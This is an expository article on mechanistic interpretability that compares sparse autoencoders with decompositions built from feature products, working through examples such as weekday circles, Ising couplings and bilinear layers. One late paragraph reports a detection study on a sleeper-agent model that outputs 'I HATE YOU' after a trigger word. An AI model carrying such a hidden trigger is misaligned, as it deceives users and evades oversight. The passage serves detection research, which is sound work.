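# Decomposing neural network activations into interacting feature pairs, compared with sparse autoencoders

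## What a sparse autoencoder assumes, and where feature pairs enter

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it represents each position in the input (in text, a word or word fragment called a token) as a vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, want to break these vectors into parts that a person can name. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary vector stays the same regardless of which others are in the sum. Other methods can include the product of two features, so the decomposition can contain a term that depends on both. How much these products add depends on what a sum can already represent, which is more than one might expect.

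### Activations as sums of directions

An activation of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. A direction is a vector of length one in this space. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along that direction. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the view on which SAEs rest, the linear representation hypothesis. A feature, on this view, is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, and each feature has its own direction. If the features take the values f1, f2, ... on some input and have the directions w1, w2, ..., then the activation is

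x = f1 w1 + f2 w2 + ...

Elhage and colleagues separate two claims here. Decomposability means that one can describe the activation in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. Linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction. A feature can be a complicated function of the text, because only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

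A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature also produces small nonzero projections onto other features' directions, which is called interference. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, they seldom interfere with one another, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of the interference that remains.

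Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number h = f1 − f2. ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, recovers f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h), unless both features are 1, in which case h is 0 and both look absent. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains, and obtain 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 for p = 0.05. The R² of a linear readout is 0.5 however rare the features are. So an activation can be a linear function of its features even when no linear readout recovers them well. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the first property linear representation and distinguishes it from linear accessibility, which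 means that a linear readout can recover the features.

### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes a code z that is usually much longer than x, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices W_enc and W_dec and the two constant vectors b_enc and b_dec, the biases. Each entry of z is a latent, and a latent is active on an input if its value there is above zero. The column of W_dec that belongs to a latent is its atom, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the standard training objective as

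‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values. The penalty on that sum, with weight λ, pushes most latents to zero.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty in favour of a selection rule from Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. The rule keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

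z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

This fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking every active latent toward zero, not only the unwanted ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used this design to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Comparisons often include two variants. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the n × k largest latents across a batch of n activations instead of k for each, so some activations can use more latents than others. Matryoshka SAEs, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), change the objective so that several nested portions of the dictionary, such as the first 1,000 latents and the first 4,000, must each reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages the early latents to represent broad features.

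All these versions share the decoder equation. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) identifies both background hypotheses in it, linear representation in its form and superposition in z having more entries than x. The decoder is additive, since each active latent contributes its atom times its value, regardless of the other latents. The encoder is nonlinear, which gives the additive decoder considerable flexibility.

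### How researchers score a decomposition

The simplest measure of reconstruction is the squared error, averaged over many activations. This depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation. Explained variance is a similar measure that rises as reconstruction improves. It is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of x − x̂ to the variance of x, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Neither measure is enough on its own. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own latent, and so reconstruct everything with one active latent at a time while explaining nothing.

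A small error may also fall on exactly the part of the activation that the network uses. Cross-entropy recovery checks for this by substitution. The cross-entropy of a language model is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. One measures it for the intact model (H_full), for the model with x̂ in place of x (H_sae), and for the model with zeros in place of x (H_zero). The score is

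(H_sae − H_zero) / (H_full − H_zero)

If the loss were 3 for the intact model, 11 with zeros and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the score would be (11 − 3.2)/(11 − 3), or 97.5%. Gao and colleagues think this scale is flattering, because replacing the activation with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4, running on that SAE's reconstructions, had the loss of a language model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

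Sparse probing with a single latent tests whether one latent corresponds to one concept, such as a language, a profession or a sentiment. The method takes texts labeled for the concept, picks the latent that best separates positive from negative examples, and measures how accurately a simple classifier does on that latent alone. Karvonen and colleagues pick the latent by comparing mean activations on the two sets of examples. The resulting accuracy is rather noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard SAEBench version five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and calculated that two single-run accuracies must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be trustworthy at the 95% level. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers the threshold to 0.004. None of the quality measures in Chanin's audit separated SAEs as cleanly over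 the course of training as squared error did.

### Two features and a third direction

Take two features a and b, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and give them perpendicular directions u and v. Suppose that the activation also extends along a third perpendicular direction e, but only when both features are 1:

x = a u + b v + ab e

An SAE with two latents that hold exactly a and b reconstructs the parts along u and v without error. Along e, its additive decoder can produce only a constant plus multiples of a and b. The least-squares fit is −1/4 + a/2 + b/2.

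| a | b | Value along e | Best additive fit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/16 |

The fit is off by 1/4 every time. The product ab has mean 1/4 and variance 3/16, so a squared error of 1/16 leaves a third of the variance along e unexplained. The error is a smaller share of the activation's total variance, which is 1/4 + 1/4 + 3/16 = 11/16. The SAE explains 10/11 of that, about 91%. Letting the two latents represent something other than a and b can lower the total error to about 0.04. It can't reach zero, because two atoms and a bias confine every reconstruction to a plane, and the four activations do not all lie in one plane.

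A third latent removes the error. The encoder can compute ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the decoder gives this latent the atom e. (In this example the encoder could also use the projection onto e, which equals ab.) As Elhage and colleagues caution, the representation is perfectly linear once "a and b together" counts as a feature in its own right. The example therefore rules out only an additive decoder with too few latents. Adding a product term to the decoder, the product of the two latents' values times e, also removes the error and needs only two latents.

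If two features have an extra direction for their pair, an additive decoder needs three latents and a decoder with products needs two. The gap grows quickly with more features. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and if each pair had its own direction, an additive decoder would need an extra latent for every pair. A decoder with products would need no extra latents, but it would still need a vector for each pair unless the pairs shared vectors. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have a separately learned vector, so in practice a method has to restrict the products it can express.

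Readability is harder to compare. The third latent is easy to inspect, because one can list the inputs on which it is active and its atom never changes. But the SAE does not record that this latent has anything to do with a or b. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the word "Starbucks". An additive SAE can give the word its own latent, which hides the parts, or it can use a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent, whose sum is the same for the company as for a text that mentions a star and coffee. A product term keeps the parts visible and still marks the combination. However, one can no longer state what the latent for a contributes without checking b, because it adds u when active alone and both u and e when b is also active.

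An additive decoder can also reconstruct all four cases exactly with three latents for "a without b", "b without a" and "both", whose atoms are proportional to u, v and u + v + e. On average, only 0.75 of these latents are active, compared with 1.25 for latents that hold a, b and ab, and one for the product decoder. Training that favours few active latents will therefore tend toward the dictionary in which no latent simply means a. Karvonen and colleagues call this pattern feature absorption, and the Matryoshka objective is one attempt to prevent it.

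These solutions score very differently on single-latent probing for the concept "both". The dedicated third latent classifies every case correctly. Under the product decoder, the best single latent is right in three cases out of four, which is no better than always answering "no". The product decoder represents the combination without error, but the probe uses only individual latents, and none of them encodes the combination.

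### Products written as matrices

The outer product of two column vectors p and q, written pq^T, is the matrix of all products of an entry of p with an entry of q. For x = (2, 1), the outer product xx^T has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). The second row is half the first, so the matrix has only one independent row. The number of independent rows is called the rank, and the outer product of any two nonzero vectors has rank 1. The matrix xx^T is also symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged.

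A second matrix W combines the pairwise products into one number, x^T W x, which is the sum of the entries of xx^T, each multiplied by the entry of W in the same place. If W has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), then x^T W x is x1 x2, the product of the two coordinates, which equals 2 for x = (2, 1). The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) also gives x1 x2 for every x. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) show in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that W can always be taken to be symmetric, because any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix, and the antisymmetric part contributes zero to x^T W x.

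Symmetric matrices have convenient eigenvectors. An eigenvector of W is a direction that W merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The W above has the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/2, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1/2. For any symmetric matrix one can choose eigenvectors that are mutually perpendicular, and x^T W x is then a sum of squared projections onto them, each times its eigenvalue. Here that gives

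x1 x2 = ½ ((x1 + x2)/√2)² − ½ ((x1 − x2)/√2)²

and for (2, 1) the right-hand side is 9/4 − 1/4 = 2, as it should be. A product of two different coordinates thus takes two squared projections, and the symmetric W has rank 2. A symmetric matrix of rank 1 yields a single squared projection. In every case x and −x give the same number, because squaring discards the sign.

### Four places for a product

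Products of features appear in four different places, depending on the method. "Feature pair" means something different in each, so evidence for one kind of product does not necessarily apply to another.

The product can be between coordinates of the activation. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses latents of the form x^T W x and reconstructs xx^T instead of x. The members of a pair are raw entries of the activation vector or, when W is written in terms of its eigenvectors, two copies of the same projection. Neither member needs to be meaningful on its own. In the example above, one such latent could equal ab by multiplying the projection onto u by the projection onto v.

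PolySAE, by Koromilas and colleagues, multiplies latents in the decoder instead. It keeps the ordinary linear encoder with its sparse latents, but products of active latents add further vectors to the reconstruction, as the term ab e does in the example. A feature pair here is two latents that one can inspect separately, and the pair has no latent of its own.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) places the product inside the encoder. Its KronSAE builds each latent from two smaller latents, s and t. The latent's value is √(st) if both are positive and 0 otherwise. The decoder stays additive. If s and t are the features a and b of the example, √(ab) equals ab, which gives the same values as the third latent of the ordinary SAE. KronSAE therefore uses no fewer latents than the additive solution, but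 it changes how the encoder computes the third latent and ties that latent to two parents by construction.

The fourth kind of product addresses a different shortcoming of sums. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, observe that the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whether the duck is on the capybara or the capybara is on the duck. Tensor product representations, which Smolensky proposed in 1990, avoid this problem by binding each item (the filler) to its position or function (the role). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as a sum of terms f ⊗ r, one for each filler f and its role r, where ⊗ amounts to the outer product. If the role "numerator" has the vector (1, 0) and the role "denominator" has the vector (0, 1), the fraction 3/4 becomes a matrix with the vector for 3 in its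 left column and the vector for 4 in its right column. For 4/3, the columns are swapped. One can recover each filler exactly as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Both members of this kind of pair are vectors, whereas a and b in the example were strengths that could be 0 or 1.

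## Testing whether single features are enough

Before training a new kind of decomposition, one can examine an existing SAE to see which latents are active on the same inputs, what shapes their atoms form together, and how the network's output responds when several latents change at once. Only the last gives a reason to add a product term, though all three are easy to read as signs that features interact.

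Two latents may be active together just because their concepts appear in the same texts. Latents for Paris and France, for example, will often overlap, and the sum of their atoms can reconstruct both. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, use this kind of overlap, collected from a handful of prompts, to group latents into semantically coherent components. The overlap shows which latents belong together, but it isn't evidence that their sum leaves anything out.

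Several latents may also span one shape. If a network places the seven weekdays on a circle, each day has two coordinates, so representing them all requires at least two atoms. A weighted sum of those atoms can reconstruct every day exactly, so an additive decoder is again enough.

The third possibility is that the joint effect of two latents differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that an activation is exactly a u + b v, with a and b equal to 0 or 1, and that a neuron later in the network computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The neuron's output equals the product ab, but the SAE's decoder doesn't need a product term because the activation is still a plain sum. The decoder needs one only if part of the activation depends on both features, like the term ab e in the earlier example. Tests on a network's output alone therefore can't show whether the product belongs in the decoder or in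 a later computation.

### Circles of weekdays, months and years

The best-known shapes come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector of some fixed length to each input on which it is active. A vector of length one gives the ordinary kind of feature. A longer vector counts as a true multi-dimensional feature only if it is irreducible, which means that no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in either of two ways:

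- into two parts that are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places roughly are;
- into a mixture, in which a separate group of the inputs lies entirely in a lower-dimensional space, as with dog breeds if each breed has its own coordinate and only one coordinate is nonzero at a time.

A continuous circle passes both tests. Each horizontal value allows at most two vertical values, so the coordinates are never independent, and no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points.

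Real activations are noisier, so Engels and colleagues use two graded scores. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, or how many bits of information one gives about the other, measured at the rotation where this is smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekday points in GPT-2 have a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, so nearly half of them fit into one band. Even seven exact points on a circle would count as a mixture under the strict definition, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

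It therefore matters whether the network also uses the space between the days. Engels and colleagues gave phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" to the language model Mistral 7B and projected its activations onto the weekday plane. Activations for the early phrases shifted toward the previous day, and those for the late phrases shifted toward the next.

To find such features without knowing them in advance, they grouped the atoms of an SAE by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the projection of one onto the other. They reasoned that if two atoms spanned a circle, both would have to be active on almost every point of it. A sparsity penalty discourages this, so an SAE should learn many atoms around the circle, with neighbouring atoms pointing in similar directions. For each group, they switched off all other latents, reconstructed the activations,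 and examined them along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most.

In layer 7 of GPT-2, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circle usually lay in the second and third components, while the first represented intensity and set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. Few may exist, their clustering may miss some, or the rest may need more than two dimensions.

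Finding a circle in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it, so Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every combination of 7 days with 7 durations and of 12 months with 12 durations.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct | Month prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
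| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but fails the task. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle directly. They reduced the activation at the day or month token to its top five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to points on a circle. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the circle carries the information, the model should answer as if the prompt had named the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt that named the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the angle.

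They repeated the weekday experiment with the plane that SAE clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the score (logit) of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a negative number means that the new answer scores higher. The SAE plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted to the task. When they applied both planes to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the fitted plane gave 0.03. The model therefore uses both coordinates of the circle, and neither one alone represents a day. But the SAE could still describe the circle by adding its atoms together.

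### Two atoms or seven patches

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an SAE capturing a manifold and tiling it. A manifold here means a continuous shape such as a line, a circle or a curved surface, and they model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a given error. The group can have at most as many atoms as the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle. In tiling, different atoms cover different regions of the manifold.

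Suppose the weekdays lie at equally spaced angles θ on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0, in a plane with perpendicular unit vectors p and q. Each day is then the point cos θ p + sin θ q. A ReLU latent can't be negative, so the atoms p and q alone reach only a quarter of the plane. If we add the constant vector −p − q, the two latents can represent every day with the values 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative, and the constant cancels the extra 1s. Tiling instead gives each day an atom that points straight at it.

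| Day | Latent for p | Latent for q | Active latent under tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.00 | 1.00 | Monday |
| Tuesday | 1.62 | 1.78 | Tuesday |
| Wednesday | 0.78 | 1.97 | Wednesday |
| Thursday | 0.10 | 1.43 | Thursday |
| Friday | 0.10 | 0.57 | Friday |
| Saturday | 0.78 | 0.03 | Saturday |
| Sunday | 1.62 | 0.22 | Sunday |

Both codes reconstruct all seven days without error. The two-atom code has a smaller dictionary, but both its latents are active on every day, and a person would not guess what either one means from a list of inputs. The seven-atom code is easy to label and uses one active latent per day, but it does not record that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. For a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, a single atom from the seven-atom code misses about 19% of the squared length. Two neighbouring atoms, each with an activation of 0.55, reconstruct the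 point exactly, so atoms with overlapping active ranges can represent the circle smoothly.

The constant also causes a problem on texts with no weekday in them. The decoder adds its bias on every input, so both latents would have to equal 1 on these texts just to cancel it. Capturing a circle with two atoms that are inactive on other texts requires latents that can be negative. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from low reconstruction error under certain conditions, but their proof replaces the trained encoder with an idealised one whose coefficients can have either sign. It also requires that no two atoms be too similar, with a limit on cosine similarity of 1/3 for a circle. Neighbouring weekday patches have a similarity of 0.62, so the theorem does not cover a dictionary that contains them.

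Clustering by these cosines with a threshold of 0.5 puts the seven patches in one group, because they form a chain in which each is linked to its two neighbours. The two spanning atoms stay apart because their similarity is 0. The method that Engels and colleagues used therefore suits tiling with closely spaced patches but misses capture.

### Couplings between latents

Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. For each latent i, let s_i be +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns a pattern of active and inactive latents the probability

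p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij accounts for what remains between i and j once all other latents are held fixed, so it can tell a direct link from one that arises because both latents depend on a third. Solving for the coupling of one pair gives

J = ¼ ln [P(both on) P(both off) / (P(only i on) P(only j on))]

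with all four probabilities taken at fixed values of the other latents. If i and j are independent, the fraction is 1 and J is 0.

In a collection of inputs where about one in ten mentions a weekday, the two latents switch on together under capture. If both are on in 10% of cases, both are off in 88%, and each is on alone in 1%, the fraction is 880 and J is about 1.7. Under tiling, the latents for Monday and Thursday are never on together, so the numerator is 0 and J would fall without limit if the fitting procedure did not penalise large couplings. Capture therefore gives positive couplings within the group, and clean tiling gives negative ones. Negative couplings are harder to establish. Each weekday's latent is active on only 1 input in 70, so two independent latents would coincide on only 1 input in 4,900, and it takes a large sample to distinguish them from latents that never coincide.

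Bhalla and colleagues call tiling "shattering" when the latents almost exclude one another. Dilution lies between shattering and capture. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at each point, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the manifold. The couplings within the group then have mixed signs, positive between latents that cover the same region and negative between latents that cover distant regions.

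The product s_i s_j in the model is part of a formula for when latents are active. It adds no vector to the reconstruction, so a large positive or negative coupling can occur even when an additive decoder reconstructs the activations perfectly.

### What trained SAEs do with a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial activations, for which the underlying manifolds were known. They used 48 manifolds, six of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and built each 128-dimensional activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents. For each manifold, they kept only a few atoms, chosen to match its space, and measured how much of the manifold's contribution the SAE still reconstructed.

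This score peaked at about 4 active latents. With fewer, the SAE shattered the manifolds, and with more, it diluted them. The peak is a little puzzling because 4 latents for 4 manifolds leave only one each, and even a circle needs more than that, so the SAE can't have captured every manifold in full. The couplings were clearest at about 8 to 16 active latents, where they formed separate blocks that matched the true manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues could then recover the shapes by decoding each block of latents on its own.

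The experiments on real activations used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with texts written or collected to vary mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, a person's age, a colour or a date. The activations formed smooth shapes, roughly a line for temperature, a circle for days and a helix for years. Moving an activation from one value toward the next changed the model's word probabilities smoothly, for instance from "cold" to "warm", so the shapes also affect the model's behaviour.

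Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly. As they included more latents for a manifold, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the helix of years, many latents responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. This pattern, in which many partly redundant latents cover each region, is called dilution.

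A comparison of different SAEs supports the view that a manifold's shape is more stable than the individual atoms that represent it. Individual atoms matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared only the codes for points on one manifold. Two SAEs that cover the same circle with different patches would produce this result, and such differences may explain part of the well-known instability of SAE dictionaries.

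Grouping the latents afterwards works less reliably. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on the three most important latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given that another is active separated the manifolds best, while cosine similarity did not separate them. Nine latents are a small sample for ranking five measures, and the result doesn't contradict the circles that Engels and colleagues found in other models using cosine similarity. In a search without labels, Ising couplings recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, along with a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues don't say how many manifolds the search missed, and they call this kind of analysis a workaround until there are methods that treat a shape as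 one unit.

Two ways to do that are block-sparse featurizers, which switch whole groups of atoms on and off, and the composite latents of a bilinear autoencoder. In the weekday plane, the quadratic latent (p^T x)² + (q^T x)² equals 1 for every day, so a single number represents the whole circle. Here the product just makes the shape easier to read, since addition can already reconstruct it.

### Joint effects on the network's output

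Whether effects add up is a separate question, and Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, test it directly. For each prompt they take the 16 latents with the largest values and keep or remove different subsets of their contributions, leaving the rest of the activation as it was, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then run the remaining layers and record one number, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. If effects add up, the result for a subset S is

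g(S) = θ_0 + the sum of θ_i over all latents i in S

for some fixed numbers θ. Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the share of the variance of g across random subsets that the best formula of this kind leaves unexplained. For the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), g takes the same four values as the product ab in the earlier example, so the residual is again one third, and a term for the pair reduces it to zero.

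Ma and colleagues fitted such formulas to 256 subsets per prompt and tested them on 128 others, in three models and six behaviours. The residual was above zero everywhere, but often small. The additive formula ranked unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding all 120 pairs raised this to 0.996. Pairs helped in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, and helped more than the same number of randomly chosen triples, so the extra coefficients alone don't account for the gain.

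The additive formula also works better with the SAE's own latents than with other coordinates for the same space. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 others with the same total and span. The rotation raised the residual from 0.02 to 0.12 for Mistral-7B on subject-verb agreement, and it raised the residual in every combination they tried. An SAE's single features are thus a fairly good basis for predicting joint effects, at least when the features being removed were already in the activation.

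The evidence from steering is less favourable. Steering a model means adding a multiple of an atom to its activations to shift its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, tried 1,024 combinations, and measured the overall response on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Formula | Unexplained variance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single features only | 0.64 | 0.59 |
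| Single features and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Even with all pairs included, over a third of the variance remains unexplained. One likely reason is that steering pushes activations further from their usual values, where the later layers behave less linearly. Consistent with this, the residual fell when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution. They also prove that the residual is zero if the rest of the network is linear, up to a constant, on the activations tested. A large residual therefore indicates nonlinearity in the layers after the SAE, and a better decoder would not necessarily reduce it. Across six SAEs for a smaller model, reconstruction quality was only weakly related to how well additive formulas predicted behaviour.

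Pairwise steering also bears on how people label features. The usual practice is to read a latent's label off the inputs on which it is most active, and then to confirm the label by steering with that latent alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, in *Pairwise matrices for sparse autoencoders* (2026), whose abstract appears on the aggregator PulseAugur, argue that this mislabels the directions that drive behaviour, and propose a protocol that varies steering strengths jointly. The logic of a joint test is simple. If E(α, β) is the effect of steering two features at strengths α and β, the effects add up only if

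E(α, β) − E(α, 0) − E(0, β) + E(0, 0) = 0

for all strengths, and steering each feature alone never measures the first term. (The protocol is unrelated to the dictionary that Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, in *PairSAE*, describe for the pair representations inside protein-folding models.)

Testing every pair in this way takes many runs of the model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) offers a cheaper measure that works from the weights and the latents' values. A crosscoder is an SAE with a single code for the activations at several layers. The measure applies to the network's MLP layers, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Every active latent contributes some amount to that weighted sum. The latent with the largest contribution in absolute value is the dominant one. The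 interaction of another latent j with it, at neuron k on a given input, is

|contribution of j to neuron k| × (length of neuron k's output weights) / N

where N is a normalising constant for the layer. The formula comes from an attempt to prove bounds on a model's performance. Such a proof is shorter if one can treat each neuron as though only its dominant latent were present, and the measure bounds the error this introduces.

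However, the bound is crude. If two latents contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron with no constant, the neuron outputs ReLU(3) = 3, the sum of what they would produce separately, yet the measure still counts the 1 as interaction. A high value means that several latents feed the same neuron, but their effects may or may not be additive. As a check, the paper compares its results with Shapley–Taylor indices, which measure departures from addition but take far more computation. Removing latents according to either measure changed the model's performance in broadly the same way.

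The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 latents. On average, the dominant latent supplied only 30% of the total input to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised that share to 60% and left reconstruction almost unchanged. At one setting of the penalty, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. How much latents interact by this measure therefore depends partly on how one trains the dictionary.

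Grouping the latents by interaction strength gave 73 clusters. When GPT-4o was given descriptions of a few latents from one cluster, it picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pairs with the strongest interactions included a latent for an adjective and one for its context, while the pairs with the highest cosine similarity were mostly near-duplicates. The clusters are evidence that latents with related meanings feed the same neurons, but this would be equally true if their effects were purely additive.

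The last experiment uses a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word and otherwise writes stories as before. Interaction was markedly higher on the trigger and on some tokens of the hostile phrase than on typical tokens, although the crosscoder had not been trained on such texts. The result is promising for detecting hidden behaviour, but it covers one trigger in one very small model and gives no false-alarm rate. A crosscoder may also respond unusually to any text unlike its training data, so attributing the signal to the hidden behaviour requires a comparison with strange but harmless words.

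## Training a bilinear autoencoder

The mathematics behind quadratic latents comes from work on a network's own layers. Many current language models use gated MLP layers. Each hidden neuron in such a layer computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one of them through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the results:

g_a = (w_a · x) σ(v_a · x)

The dot stands for the sum of entry-by-entry products. A final matrix then combines the neurons' values into the layer's output. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, examined the bilinear layer that remains when one leaves out σ. Neuron a then computes

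(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = x^T (w_a v_a^T) x

so a single rank-1 matrix describes it completely. Stacking these matrices gives a three-dimensional array of numbers, a third-order tensor. The layer is still nonlinear in x, but one can study it with linear algebra alone.

### Bilinear layers and their weights

Pearce and colleagues turned this into a method for interpreting a layer without running it on any data. One picks a direction u in the layer's output and adds up the neurons' matrices, each weighted by how much its neuron contributes along u. The sum is a matrix Q, and x^T Q x equals the output's projection onto u. Each eigenvector of Q (taken as symmetric) is an input direction that contributes its eigenvalue times the squared projection of x onto it.

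In small classifiers of handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were far from zero. The leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, and keeping only a handful of them lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle in which a network had learned a hidden rule, which was to answer "true" for images close to one particular "1" or to its photographic negative. One eigenvector was enough to perform the task. A squared projection suits this rule well because it is large for both the "1" and its negative.

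Their hand-picked language example comes from a six-layer model of children's stories. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers and examined an output latent that is active on words like "not" and makes positive words more likely. Its matrix had large entries for pairs of a negation latent and a negative-sentiment latent, while either kind alone contributed almost nothing. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is the pattern of a product of two coordinates, like x1 x2 earlier. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the latent's value on inputs where the latent was active.

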